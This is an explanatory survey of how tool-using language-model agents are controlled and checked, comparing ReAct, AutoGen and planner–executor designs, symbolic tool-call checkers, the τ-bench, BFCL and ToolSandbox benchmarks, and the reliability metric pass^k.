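# Agent controllers and symbolic checking in tool-using language models

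## What is being compared, and what does reliability mean here?

A tool-using language model can direct other software, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. It can take actions as well as answer questions, and people usually call the whole system an agent. Agents make mistakes, some of which wrongly cancel flights or move money. Engineers have tried to reduce errors in two broad ways. One is to redesign the controller, the program that decides when to call the model, in which role, and what to do with its output. The other is to use ordinary code to check the model's tool calls against explicit rules, so that it can block bad calls before they run. Many systems do both, which makes it hard to tell which part caused an improvement.

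### One request, from message to database

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chat assistant to cancel a booking. The model can act on the airline's database only by writing a tool call, which asks the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments, such as `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="ZX41QP")`. The software runs the function and adds the result, a confirmation or an error message, to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a reply to the customer, and this repeats until the conversation ends. A careful agent would need several rounds to find the customer, read the reservation, check the fare rules, ask for confirmation, and cancel the booking.

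*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated airline, where one of the tools is `cancel_reservation`. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and permitted values of a call. The schema for `cancel_reservation` could be as short as one required string field.

A symbolic checker is code or a logic solver that accepts or rejects a tool call by explicit rules. For the cancellation, it might look up the reservation's fare class and booking time and compare them with the airline's conditions. Given the same call and the same database, it always returns the same result.

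The simplest controller is the bare loop. In ReAct, a well-known variant, the model also writes some reasoning before each tool call. Other controllers split the work between a role that writes a plan and one that carries it out, or among several agents that exchange messages.

### Five ways to get a cancellation wrong

The simulated airline has a written policy. An agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline itself has cancelled the flight, and it may always cancel a business fare. Outside those cases, economy and basic economy passengers need travel insurance that covers their reason. Against that background the request can fail in five ways:

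1. Malformed output: the model leaves off a closing bracket, and the software cannot read the call.
2. Schema violation: the call is readable, but it has a field named `booking` where the schema requires `reservation_id`.
3. Unmet precondition: the call fits the schema, but the database holds no reservation with that ID.
4. Broken policy: the reservation exists and the tool would cancel it, but the ticket is an uninsured economy fare bought last week by a customer whose plans have changed.
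5. Semantic error: the customer has two bookings that the policy allows the agent to cancel, and the model cancels the one the customer wanted to keep.

Whether a rule is a precondition or a policy depends on where it is implemented. In the retail half of τ-bench, the policy document permits exchanges only for delivered orders, and the exchange tool's code returns an error for any other order. In the airline half, the cancellation rules appear only in the policy document, which states that "The API does not check these for the agent". So when a test compares an agent "with a checker" to one "without", the tools often check some rules for both agents.

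In principle, the three kinds of machinery can catch the following:

| Failure | Schema | Symbolic checker | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Yes | Yes, but a parser is enough | Can return the error to the model and retry |
| Schema violation | Yes | Yes, by applying the schema | Can return the error and retry |
| Unmet precondition | No, it holds no data about the current state | Yes, if it can read that state | Can order a lookup first, or retry after the tool's error |
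| Broken policy | Rarely, where the rule is just a limit on a field | Yes, if someone has coded the rule and the facts are on record | Can add a reviewing role, with no guarantee |
| Semantic error | No | Only if the user's intent is on record in a form code can compare | Can ask the user to confirm |

Constrained decoding can also apply a schema earlier than the table suggests, while the model is generating its output, by blocking tokens that would break the format.

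The controller column differs in kind from the other two. A controller has no standard for judging whether a cancellation is correct. It provides chances to notice an error (a lookup, a second opinion, a question to the customer) and a way to continue afterwards. A checker has the standard, but on its own it can only reject a call. Somebody still has to decide whether the rejected call goes back to the model, goes to a human, or is dropped.

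The list covers only single calls, but some failures contain no bad call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises an earlier classification, *ToolScan*, which has seven types of error. Invalid formatting, invented function names, and wrong argument names or types all fall under malformed output or schema violation. Wrong argument values could fall under any of the list's other three categories. The list doesn't cover the remaining two types, repeated calls and missing calls, and a checker can't reject a call that the model never made.

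Yao and colleagues read 36 retail conversations in which gpt-4o, a leading model of 2024, failed. In 55% the agent had used a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information, in 25% it had made the wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in 19% it had finished only part of a compound request. These proportions are rough at best, because the sample is small and the model is old. Still, formatting does not appear among the causes, and a good share of these errors would pass any schema check.

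### Measuring reliability

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) defines reliability as "the consistent achievement of intended outcomes under stated conditions", within bounds on safety, security and cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how severe the failures are. Four measures matter most for comparing controllers and checkers, and they relate mainly to consistency and safety.

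Task success means that the final state or answer passes the benchmark's test. In τ-bench, a run scores 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues point out that a run that scores 1 may not be truly successful. For example, an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit yes has broken the policy but can still score 1.

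Executability is the share of calls, or of whole plans, that would run. A call would run if it fits its schema, its preconditions hold, and the things it refers to exist. Executability does not measure whether the call was wanted. In the retail tests, gpt-4o made 0.46 calls per task with IDs that did not exist, compared with 2.08 for the weaker gpt-3.5-turbo.

The policy-violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks at least one rule about when it may use a tool. Some studies could count violations per call instead, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing two figures. The rate also counts a skipped confirmation the same as a large wrongful refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole course of a run as well as its result.

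The last measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where the thousandth customer with the same request should get the same treatment as the first. To estimate it, run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

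The denominator counts the ways to pick k trials out of n, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only successes. With 8 trials, 6 successes and k = 4, that gives 15/70, or 21%. Raising the raw success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overstates the true value on average. A similar metric from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On the same 8 trials, pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures any four trials include at least one success.

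Agents with the same average success rate, or pass^1, can differ greatly in reliability. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass^8 of 0.4%. In the 2024 retail tests, gpt-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of a little under 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, though many tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

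### Small errors over many calls

A similar calculation applies inside a single run. An agent that gets 98% of its calls right sounds dependable. If a task needs 20 calls and every one has to be right, the chance of finishing cleanly is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If a checker catches 80% of the errors and the agent repairs every error caught, the error rate per call drops from 2% to 0.4%. The probability that all twenty calls are correct is then $0.996^{20} \approx 0.92$, so failures fall from one run in three to one in thirteen. A run of twenty calls is long but realistic, since the banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) require 9.5 calls on average and 33 at most.

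This is the basic argument for checkers, and it depends on assumptions that don't hold in real systems. The first is that the agent fixes every error the checker catches. If it fixes only half of them, the figure is 79%, not 92%. The stopped calls still do no damage, so the policy-violation rate may improve a good deal while task success barely changes.

The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct call. If it rejects 1% of correct calls and each rejection makes the run fail, the figure falls to 76% even with perfect repair, and most of the gain is lost. If it rejects more than about 1.6%, the agent would do better without a checker.

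Independence is the weakest assumption, because errors in real conversations cause other errors. The *τ³-Bench* announcement from Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, describes telephone agents that mishear a name or an email address, fail to authenticate the caller, and then fail at every later step. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without any error than the 67% figure implies, and catching the first mistake helps far more than catching a later one.

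The 80% figure is plausible only where most errors contradict something that code can look up. A checker that tests only formats and types would have caught few of gpt-4o's retail failures.

### The benchmarks

Three families of tests supply much of the evidence on these systems, and they score different things.

The benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) began with single function calls. It parses each call into a syntax tree and compares it with a reference. This check doesn't require running the function, so the test can cover thousands of functions. Version 4 also has longer tasks. According to *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), its overall score is weighted 40% for web search and memory, 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for author-written calls, user-contributed calls, and cases where the model should recognise that no function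 fits.

The multi-turn part replays a fixed script of user messages and, turn by turn, compares the state of a simulated system and the values returned by tools with a reference. Half of its 800 items leave out a function or a piece of information that the model should ask for. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips the turn where the model should ask. When they added one line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask questions, its score on the items with missing information rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, with no detectable change in its ability to tell when it should act. Because of this flaw, a controller that correctly pauses to confirm, or a checker that correctly blocks a guess, could lose points.

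*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that comes closest to testing preconditions. It has 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools, many of which depend on hidden state. For example, sending a message fails while cellular service is off, and the agent cannot turn the service on while the phone is in low battery mode. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely a run matches a set of milestones, which are events that must happen in a certain order. If the run triggers a "minefield", an event that must not happen, the score drops to 0. Because runs can earn partial credit, the average score is not a success rate.

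The τ-bench family simulates customer service, with a second language model playing the customer. The original τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and scores them by the final state of the database and the information given to the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain of 114 tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. These tasks test whether the phone or account ends up in the required condition. The paper briefly describes pass^k as the fraction of k runs that succeed, but that would be average success, so the formula above is the one to use.

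The 2026 release, τ³, added voice calls and the banking domain, where agents must search 698 documents for rules and some of their tools. Success again depends on the final database. The best system at release had a pass^1 of 25.5%, and no system had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Barres reported that the best pass^1 had reached 37.4% by May 2026.

The same release corrected tasks in the older domains. According to a Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Each task is worth two percentage points. A gain of a few points on the original airline set is therefore very weak evidence.

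### What each part adds

Nowaczyk treats the planner, the tool selector, the schema and precondition checks, and the verifier as separate components that a designer can combine. For instance, a designer can add strict schema validation to a ReAct-style loop or to a team of agents. His larger claim is that reliability is mainly a property of the architecture. He supports it with design reasoning and a worked example about a vehicle fleet, not measurements.

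A better controller and a checker can be used together, so it is useful to measure what each adds to a system that already has the other. The cleanest test compares four systems with the same model, tools and tasks: a plain loop, the new controller alone, the checker alone, and both together. If the checker adds ten points to the plain loop but only two to the system with the new controller, the two parts were probably catching many of the same errors.

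## How do ReAct, AutoGen and planner–executor systems choose and run tool calls?

In most comparisons the plain loop is some version of ReAct. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced it when researchers mostly studied reasoning in text and acting through tools as separate topics. (Shunyu Yao, the first author, later led the work on τ-bench too.)

### The ReAct loop

Suppose the airline customer wants to cancel booking ZX41QP and has already confirmed it, and the model mistypes the ID on its first try. A ReAct run could go like this:

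| Round | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the fare class before I can cancel. | `get_reservation(reservation_id="ZX41OP")` | Error: reservation not found |
| 2 | I typed an O where the customer wrote a Q. | `get_reservation(reservation_id="ZX41QP")` | Business fare, booked nine days ago |
| 3 | The policy always allows cancelling a business fare. | `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="ZX41QP")` | Cancelled |

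The model alone chooses which tool to call next. The program around it only extracts the tool call from each reply, runs it and passes back the result, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on rounds.

Yao and colleagues write this as a policy, in the mathematical sense of a rule for choosing actions. At step t the agent has a context made of all its observations o and actions a so far,

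$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and it picks the next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. An ordinary agent picks from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of tool calls. ReAct enlarges the set to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is an action from $\mathcal{L}$. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, so the context just grows by one entry: $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. It can only help by being there for the model to read when it picks the next call.

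The formula also implies that the loop can detect only errors that leave some trace in $c_t$. The typo in round 1 left one because the lookup tool returned an error. If ZX41OP had been another customer's booking, the lookup would have succeeded, and the model would have had to detect the mistake from the passenger's name. An error about the cancellation rules would have left no trace, because the airline tools in τ-bench don't check those rules. The third call would have returned "Cancelled" for an uninsured economy fare too.

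### ReAct's original results

Yao and colleagues did no training for their main experiments. They prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with a few example runs written by people. Two of the tests, HotpotQA and FEVER, used Wikipedia. HotpotQA questions need facts from at least two articles, and FEVER claims must be marked as supported, refuted or undecidable. The model had three tools. One returned the first five sentences of an article, another found the next sentence containing a given string, and the last submitted the answer.

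The baselines used the same worked runs with parts removed. One kept only the tool calls, and another, called "chain of thought", kept only the thoughts, so the model reasoned from memory.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote of 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Tool calls only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
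| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then the vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2% | 64.6% |

These results are modest for such an influential method. Adding thoughts to tool calls raised scores by about two points, and on HotpotQA ReAct did slightly worse than the same model answering directly with no tools. The best scores came from combining ReAct with the vote, where a simple rule in the controller decided when to switch.

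The researchers also read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each for ReAct and for chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including a common pattern of repeating the same thoughts and calls, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. The model had trouble recovering even from an empty search result, which is an easy error to see, so putting an error message in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will correct the error.

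ReAct did much better on tasks with long sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. On 134 unseen games, ReAct's best prompt solved 71%, against 45% for the best prompt with tool calls only and 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs per task type. Those are best-case figures, and ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for tool calls only and 59.6% for human experts.

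Yao and colleagues credit the free-form thoughts for the ALFWorld result. When they limited the thoughts to comments on the current state and what remained to be done, the best score fell to 53%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) gives a different explanation. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test task, not on the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could lower performance.

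Similarity between the examples and the test tasks can't fully explain the 2022 results, because the tool-calls-only prompts used the same example runs. But the thoughts in those examples broke the goal into subgoals, and each set of examples came from the same type of task as the test. The model may have been following a procedure the researchers had written more than reasoning its way through the game.

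### AutoGen: the loop as a conversation

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the loop out of agents that send each other messages. Every agent has the same interface for sending messages, receiving them and generating replies. An agent that receives a message replies automatically unless a stopping condition holds. A language model, a person or ordinary code can produce the reply. The order of events follows from who answers whom, so no central program has to direct the conversation.

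AutoGen's basic setup has two agents, a model-driven assistant and a "user proxy". The assistant writes Python code or a tool call. The user proxy runs it and replies with the output, but the developer can have it give a human the chance to step in first. If the program crashes, the user proxy sends back the error report, and the assistant has standing instructions to fix the problem and send new code. The assistant ends the chat by writing "TERMINATE", and the developer can also cap the number of automatic replies. This is the same cycle as ReAct's, with the user proxy's reply as the observation.

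With more agents, AutoGen can run a group chat. A manager repeatedly selects the next speaker, collects that agent's reply, and broadcasts it to the other agents. It selects the speaker by prompting a model with the agents' roles and the conversation so far, which adds another model decision that can go wrong.

AutoGen can therefore notice an error when a program crashes or when another agent comments on it. A single ReAct agent has no other agent to comment, and it learns of a crash only if its tools report one. In AutoGen, code that runs cleanly but computes the wrong thing still goes unnoticed unless a reviewing agent sees the flaw. In one of three runs that Wu and colleagues made on a number theory problem, the code executed without trouble and returned a wrong answer.

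#### AutoGen's original results

On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, AutoGen's basic pair of agents, running on GPT-4, solved 69.48%, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. GPT-4 alone had no Python, so the improvement could come from the conversation between agents, from Python, or from both, and no run in the paper separates the two. Python wasn't enough by itself, since a ReAct agent from LangChain, another framework, also had it and did worse than GPT-4 alone on a 120-problem subset.

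On ALFWorld, two AutoGen agents solved 54% of the games on average, the same as ReAct in the AutoGen team's rerun, although ReAct ran on text-davinci-003 and AutoGen on GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding a third "grounding" agent raised AutoGen's average to 69%. This agent supplied household facts, such as that you must take an object before you can examine it, at the start of the game and whenever the assistant produced the same action three times in a row. The researchers chose these facts by reading failed attempts. The 15-point gain therefore came from good hints and a check for repeated actions, not from the number of agents.

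In that setup, the game accepts only certain commands, so the executor compared each of the assistant's outputs with all the valid commands and ran the most similar one. Malformed actions therefore never reached the game. This is a crude way of forcing output into a permitted format, and the headline comparison of two agents with three doesn't show that this step was used.

Another experiment used a separate agent to screen code. In a system for answering supply chain questions, a Writer agent produced code, a Safeguard agent (also a model) judged whether it was safe, and a Commander ran it or sent it back. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, this design identified unsafe code better than a single agent that both wrote and screened it. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5-turbo.

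The evidence for group chat is thin. Wu and colleagues wrote 12 complex tasks and gave them to a pair of agents and to a group of four: a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. With GPT-4, the pair solved 9 tasks and the group solved 11. The same group solved only 8 when the manager used a differently worded prompt to choose speakers. The change in wording made a bigger difference than the two extra agents, but 12 tasks are too few for either difference to mean much.

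The most telling experiment for this comparison is a chess game in which two agents play by chatting and a third, the board agent, translates each message into standard chess notation and tests the move against the rules. If the move is illegal, the player gets an error and has to try again. A model does the translating but code checks the move, so the board agent acts as a symbolic checker inside a multi-agent system. It checks only legality, so it accepts bad moves that are legal. When Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and instead prompted the players to make sure all moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the game. They give one demonstration and no counts, but it isolates the effect of putting a rule in code instead of in a prompt.

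Wu and colleagues found that CAMEL, a system in which agents play roles but can't run code, failed to solve most problems. They concluded that role-play between models is insufficient without tools. Controlled tests of what the extra agents add came later.

### Planner–executor systems

ReAct does not require the model to plan beyond the next call. A planner–executor system does, by having a planner write out the steps and an executor then carry them out. For a cancellation, the planner might write: read the reservation, look up the fare rules, look up the insurance, work out the refund, cancel.

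These systems differ most in what happens to the plan once results come in. A plan written once needs a single planning call, and a person or a program can inspect all of it before anything runs. But it reflects only the information available at the start. Nowaczyk lists stale plans among the typical failures of planning architectures, which long predate language models. Suppose the reservation shows that the airline has already cancelled the flight. The insurance lookup is then pointless and the refund calculation may use the wrong rule, yet every remaining step will run without an error.

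The other extreme is to revise the plan after each result. This catches the cancelled flight, but it requires another planning call each time, and the model may stray from the task in any of them. Many systems compromise by keeping the plan until something triggers a review. Nowaczyk connects this to older "belief–desire–intention" agents, which kept an adopted plan until, say, a precondition failed or new evidence arrived. Microsoft's guide for developers leaving AutoGen documents a current example, the "Magentic" pattern, in which a manager agent coordinates a team and the developer limits the number of rounds, stalls and resets. A person can also review the plan before work begins.

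In all these designs, the executor can detect when a tool call fails. The failure improves the plan only if the controller reports it to the planner, which a strict plan-once system doesn't do.

A plan can be a directed acyclic graph instead of a list. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one call to another means that the second needs the first one's output; the arrows never form a loop. The executor can run any call whose inputs are ready, so in the cancellation example it could look up the fare rules and the insurance at the same time.

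#### Beyond ReAct

In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for planning the whole task up front. They argue that a step-by-step agent gets stuck in "local optimization traps", where it takes the call that looks best at the moment and misses a better overall route and chances to run calls in parallel. Their planner reads the request and the available tools and writes the full graph of tool calls in one pass, which GPT-4o then executes.

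No large set of such plans existed, so they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, generate one from a library of 4,535 tools. It invented a workflow, wrote a user request to match, and then planned again from the request alone. The last plan became the reference answer. The planners were small models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate 3,000 reference plans. All but the smallest, whose training was unstable, then went through reinforcement learning on problems that they solved only some of the time, with this reward:

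$$R = \begin{cases} -10 & \text{if the plan does not parse or contains a cycle} \\ -2 & \text{if parts of it are disconnected} \\ 5 \cdot F_1 + 5 \cdot [\text{exact match}] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $F_1$ measures how well the plan's arrows match the reference's, and the bracket is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 otherwise. The first two lines are a symbolic check on the plan's form, made during training instead of before execution.

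On 500 easy and 500 hard requests, the planners compared as follows:

| Planner | Exact match, easy | Exact match, hard | Choice of tools, hard (F1) | Dependencies, hard (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 9.8% | 0.856 | 0.464 |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.897 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 8.2% | 0.814 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 78.1% | 29.5% | 0.910 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning | 80.3% | 31.9% | 0.904 | 0.659 |

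Training a small model clearly helped, and most of the gain came from imitation. The large models picked nearly as many of the right tools but were much worse at reproducing the dependencies. The DeepSeek-V3 result is a reason for caution, though, because that model wrote the reference plans and matched them only 8.2% of the time on the hard set. Many hard requests probably have several acceptable plans, and part of what the trained planners learned was probably the conventions of this dataset.

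Whether the plans get tasks done matters more. Wei and colleagues tested this on StableToolBench, which uses cached and simulated tools so that results don't depend on live services. Some of the competing systems used DFSDT, a depth-first search in which the agent can return to an earlier point and try something else. The step counts below are averages over the benchmark's six categories.

| System | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
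|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with ReAct | 47.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 48.2% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B planner with GPT-4o as executor | 59.8% | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with DFSDT | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| GPT-4 with DFSDT | 70.3% | 10.5 |

The planner system beat GPT-4 with ReAct by almost 12 points and used fewer steps. However, its executor was GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 used with ReAct, so the comparison can't establish Wei and colleagues' interpretation that a better planning strategy can matter more than a stronger model. A fair test would have also run GPT-4o with ReAct. On the benchmark's second measure, how often a system's result beats that of GPT-3.5 with ReAct, GPT-4 with ReAct scored higher than the planner system, 58.7% to 55.0%.

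The search results fit less well with the case for global planning. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the table, solved more tasks than the planner system when it could backtrack from mistakes, though it needed almost six times as many steps. But Wei and colleagues also mention DTA-Llama, which runs calls in parallel and adapts over several rounds. It has a higher reported success rate than their system and takes 2.4 steps per task, nearly as few as theirs. They acknowledge that their own system "has only one chance" to get the plan right. On this benchmark, being able to correct mistakes appears to matter more than starting with a good plan.

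### What has become of ReAct and AutoGen

ReAct is now largely built into the models and the standard software around them. In 2022 the controller had to extract the tool call from free text, and the model learned the format only from the examples in its prompt. With native function calling, the developer sends each tool's schema with the request, and a model trained to call tools returns a structured call. The rest of the loop stays the same. Wei and colleagues describe native calls as more reliable than ReAct's original format. Yao and colleagues had seen early signs that training would help. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods they compared, but after training on 3,000 successful runs it did best.

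In *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention*, Ahmed and Deshpande (2026) built the same team of agents in ten current frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They implemented ReAct as instructions in the system prompt, with no control code of its own. The main program took 52 to 88 lines, depending on the framework. The model's output determines whether calls run one at a time or in parallel, so parallel calls no longer require a separate planner. A "ReAct baseline" in a recent paper can thus mean either the 2022 text format or a modern native loop, and beating the text format is much less impressive.

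AutoGen is now a legacy project. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced its successor, Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit for connecting models to company systems. Microsoft said developers wanted AutoGen's inventiveness and Semantic Kernel's stability in one product. When the preview came out, VentureBeat quoted the company as promising continued bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April and told AutoGen users it was time to migrate. The notice on Microsoft's *AutoGen* code page now describes the project as community managed, with no new features to come.

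Version 1.0 of Agent Framework, Microsoft's successor to AutoGen, includes group chat and several other patterns that came out of AutoGen and Microsoft Research. By late July 2026, Microsoft had also released a "harness" that supplies the loop and planning, so developers no longer have to write either.

The migration guide describes changes relevant to reliability. AutoGen's standard assistant made one round of tool calls unless the developer raised the limit, whereas the new agent keeps calling tools until it can answer. AutoGen's graph feature broadcast every message to all agents, but the new workflows send each message along a defined path to a step that expects that type of data. A step can be an agent or an ordinary function. Workflows can also pause for a person's approval and save their progress.

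Unlike AutoGen, the new framework also has middleware, which is code that runs before a tool call and can stop it. This is an obvious place for developers to put a symbolic checker, such as the validators that some systems add to a ReAct loop. A very simple example in Microsoft's guide blocks any call whose arguments contain the word "password" and prints a notice for the developer. It gives the model no explanation, so the model may well try the same call again.

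## Do planning roles and extra agents reduce errors on their own?

In the early AutoGen experiments, bigger teams usually also had something else, such as Python or hand-picked hints, so it was unclear from the results what the extra agents added. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test meant to isolate the effect of team organisation. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in five arrangements. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations.

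All arrangements had the same tools and prompts. They differ in who communicates with whom:

- Single agent: one model works alone in a loop.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system strings their outputs together without comparing them.
- Central: a coordinating model splits the task among three agents, reviews what they send back and combines it, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
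- Hybrid: a coordinator runs the team, but the agents can also message each other.

The coordinator is the closest thing to a planner in this study, since it divides the task and assigns the parts. The table below gives the single agent's success rate, averaged over models, and how much three of the team designs raised or lowered it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised |
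|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office software) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

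These are relative changes, so +80.8% on Finance Agent means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the grid and crafts the wall. A centrally coordinated team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, but only the crafting agent had any real work to do, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Financial research can be divided into independent tasks, so one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations.

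On Finance Agent, three independent agents that searched separately, with no coordinator or debate, improved on the single agent by 57%. That is roughly 70% of the best team's gain, so the coordinator's planning and reviewing account for at most the rest.

Even that comparison may not be entirely fair to the single agent. Kim and colleagues say they matched all systems on reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per task. But they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the central team, though their average success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%). Both statements can be true only if the central team used about three times as many tokens in total, so the matched count probably excludes some tokens, such as those in messages between agents.

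### Many tools, and agents that already do well

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It accounts for about 37% of the variation among combinations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only model ability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little to the prediction.

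One of the two main warnings they draw from the equation is that teams are at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools, because coordination uses up effort that the agents need for choosing and combining calls. The evidence is an interaction (coefficient −0.096, p = 0.002) between the number of tools and "efficiency", the success rate divided by the relative number of turns.

This is weak support. WorkBench, with 16 tools, is the only benchmark with more than seven, and there the decentralised team beat the single agent. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the dependence between results from the same benchmark, p rose to 0.205. The negative sign of the interaction is also odd, because single agents have the highest efficiency, so it means that their advantage shrinks as tools are added. Taken alone, it points towards teams on tool-heavy tasks rather than away from them.

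The other warning is that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better, and tend to hurt once its success rate exceeds roughly 45%. The results by model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit this well. The best of the four teams beat the single agent wherever it scored below 45%, but a team did so only once where it scored 45% or above. GPT-5-nano, a small model, fixed 1 of 20 bugs alone and 7 of 20 under a coordinator, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 14 to 10.

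Part of this pattern could be chance, though. With 20 tasks per combination, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points. Extreme scores are partly luck, so the best of four further attempts will usually beat a very low score, and a very high score is hard to repeat.

Kim and colleagues call the falling returns their most robust finding, but the term that represents them had p = 0.105 in their stricter test. The result that remained significant in that test (p = 0.004) supports a different claim, that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. Falling returns are still plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors for teammates to catch and the team adds new ways to fail. The 45% line is best treated as a rough guide, since central coordination didn't help on BrowseComp-Plus or Terminal-Bench even though both are well below that line on average.

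The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 54% for a version that used only model ability. But on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly ranked the hybrid team first for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one team still beat the single agent for each model, by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for each Gemini model.

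In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues built centrally coordinated teams from one strong and one weak model of the same family to test how much it matters which one does the planning. In all three families, a weak coordinator with strong workers beat a strong coordinator with weak workers, by 2 to 5 points. With 100 tasks, a difference of that size means little in any one family, but if good planning mattered more than good execution, one would expect the teams with strong coordinators to do better.

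### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centrally coordinated teams, with a single agent set at 1. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents failed on 17 times as many tasks, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of them.

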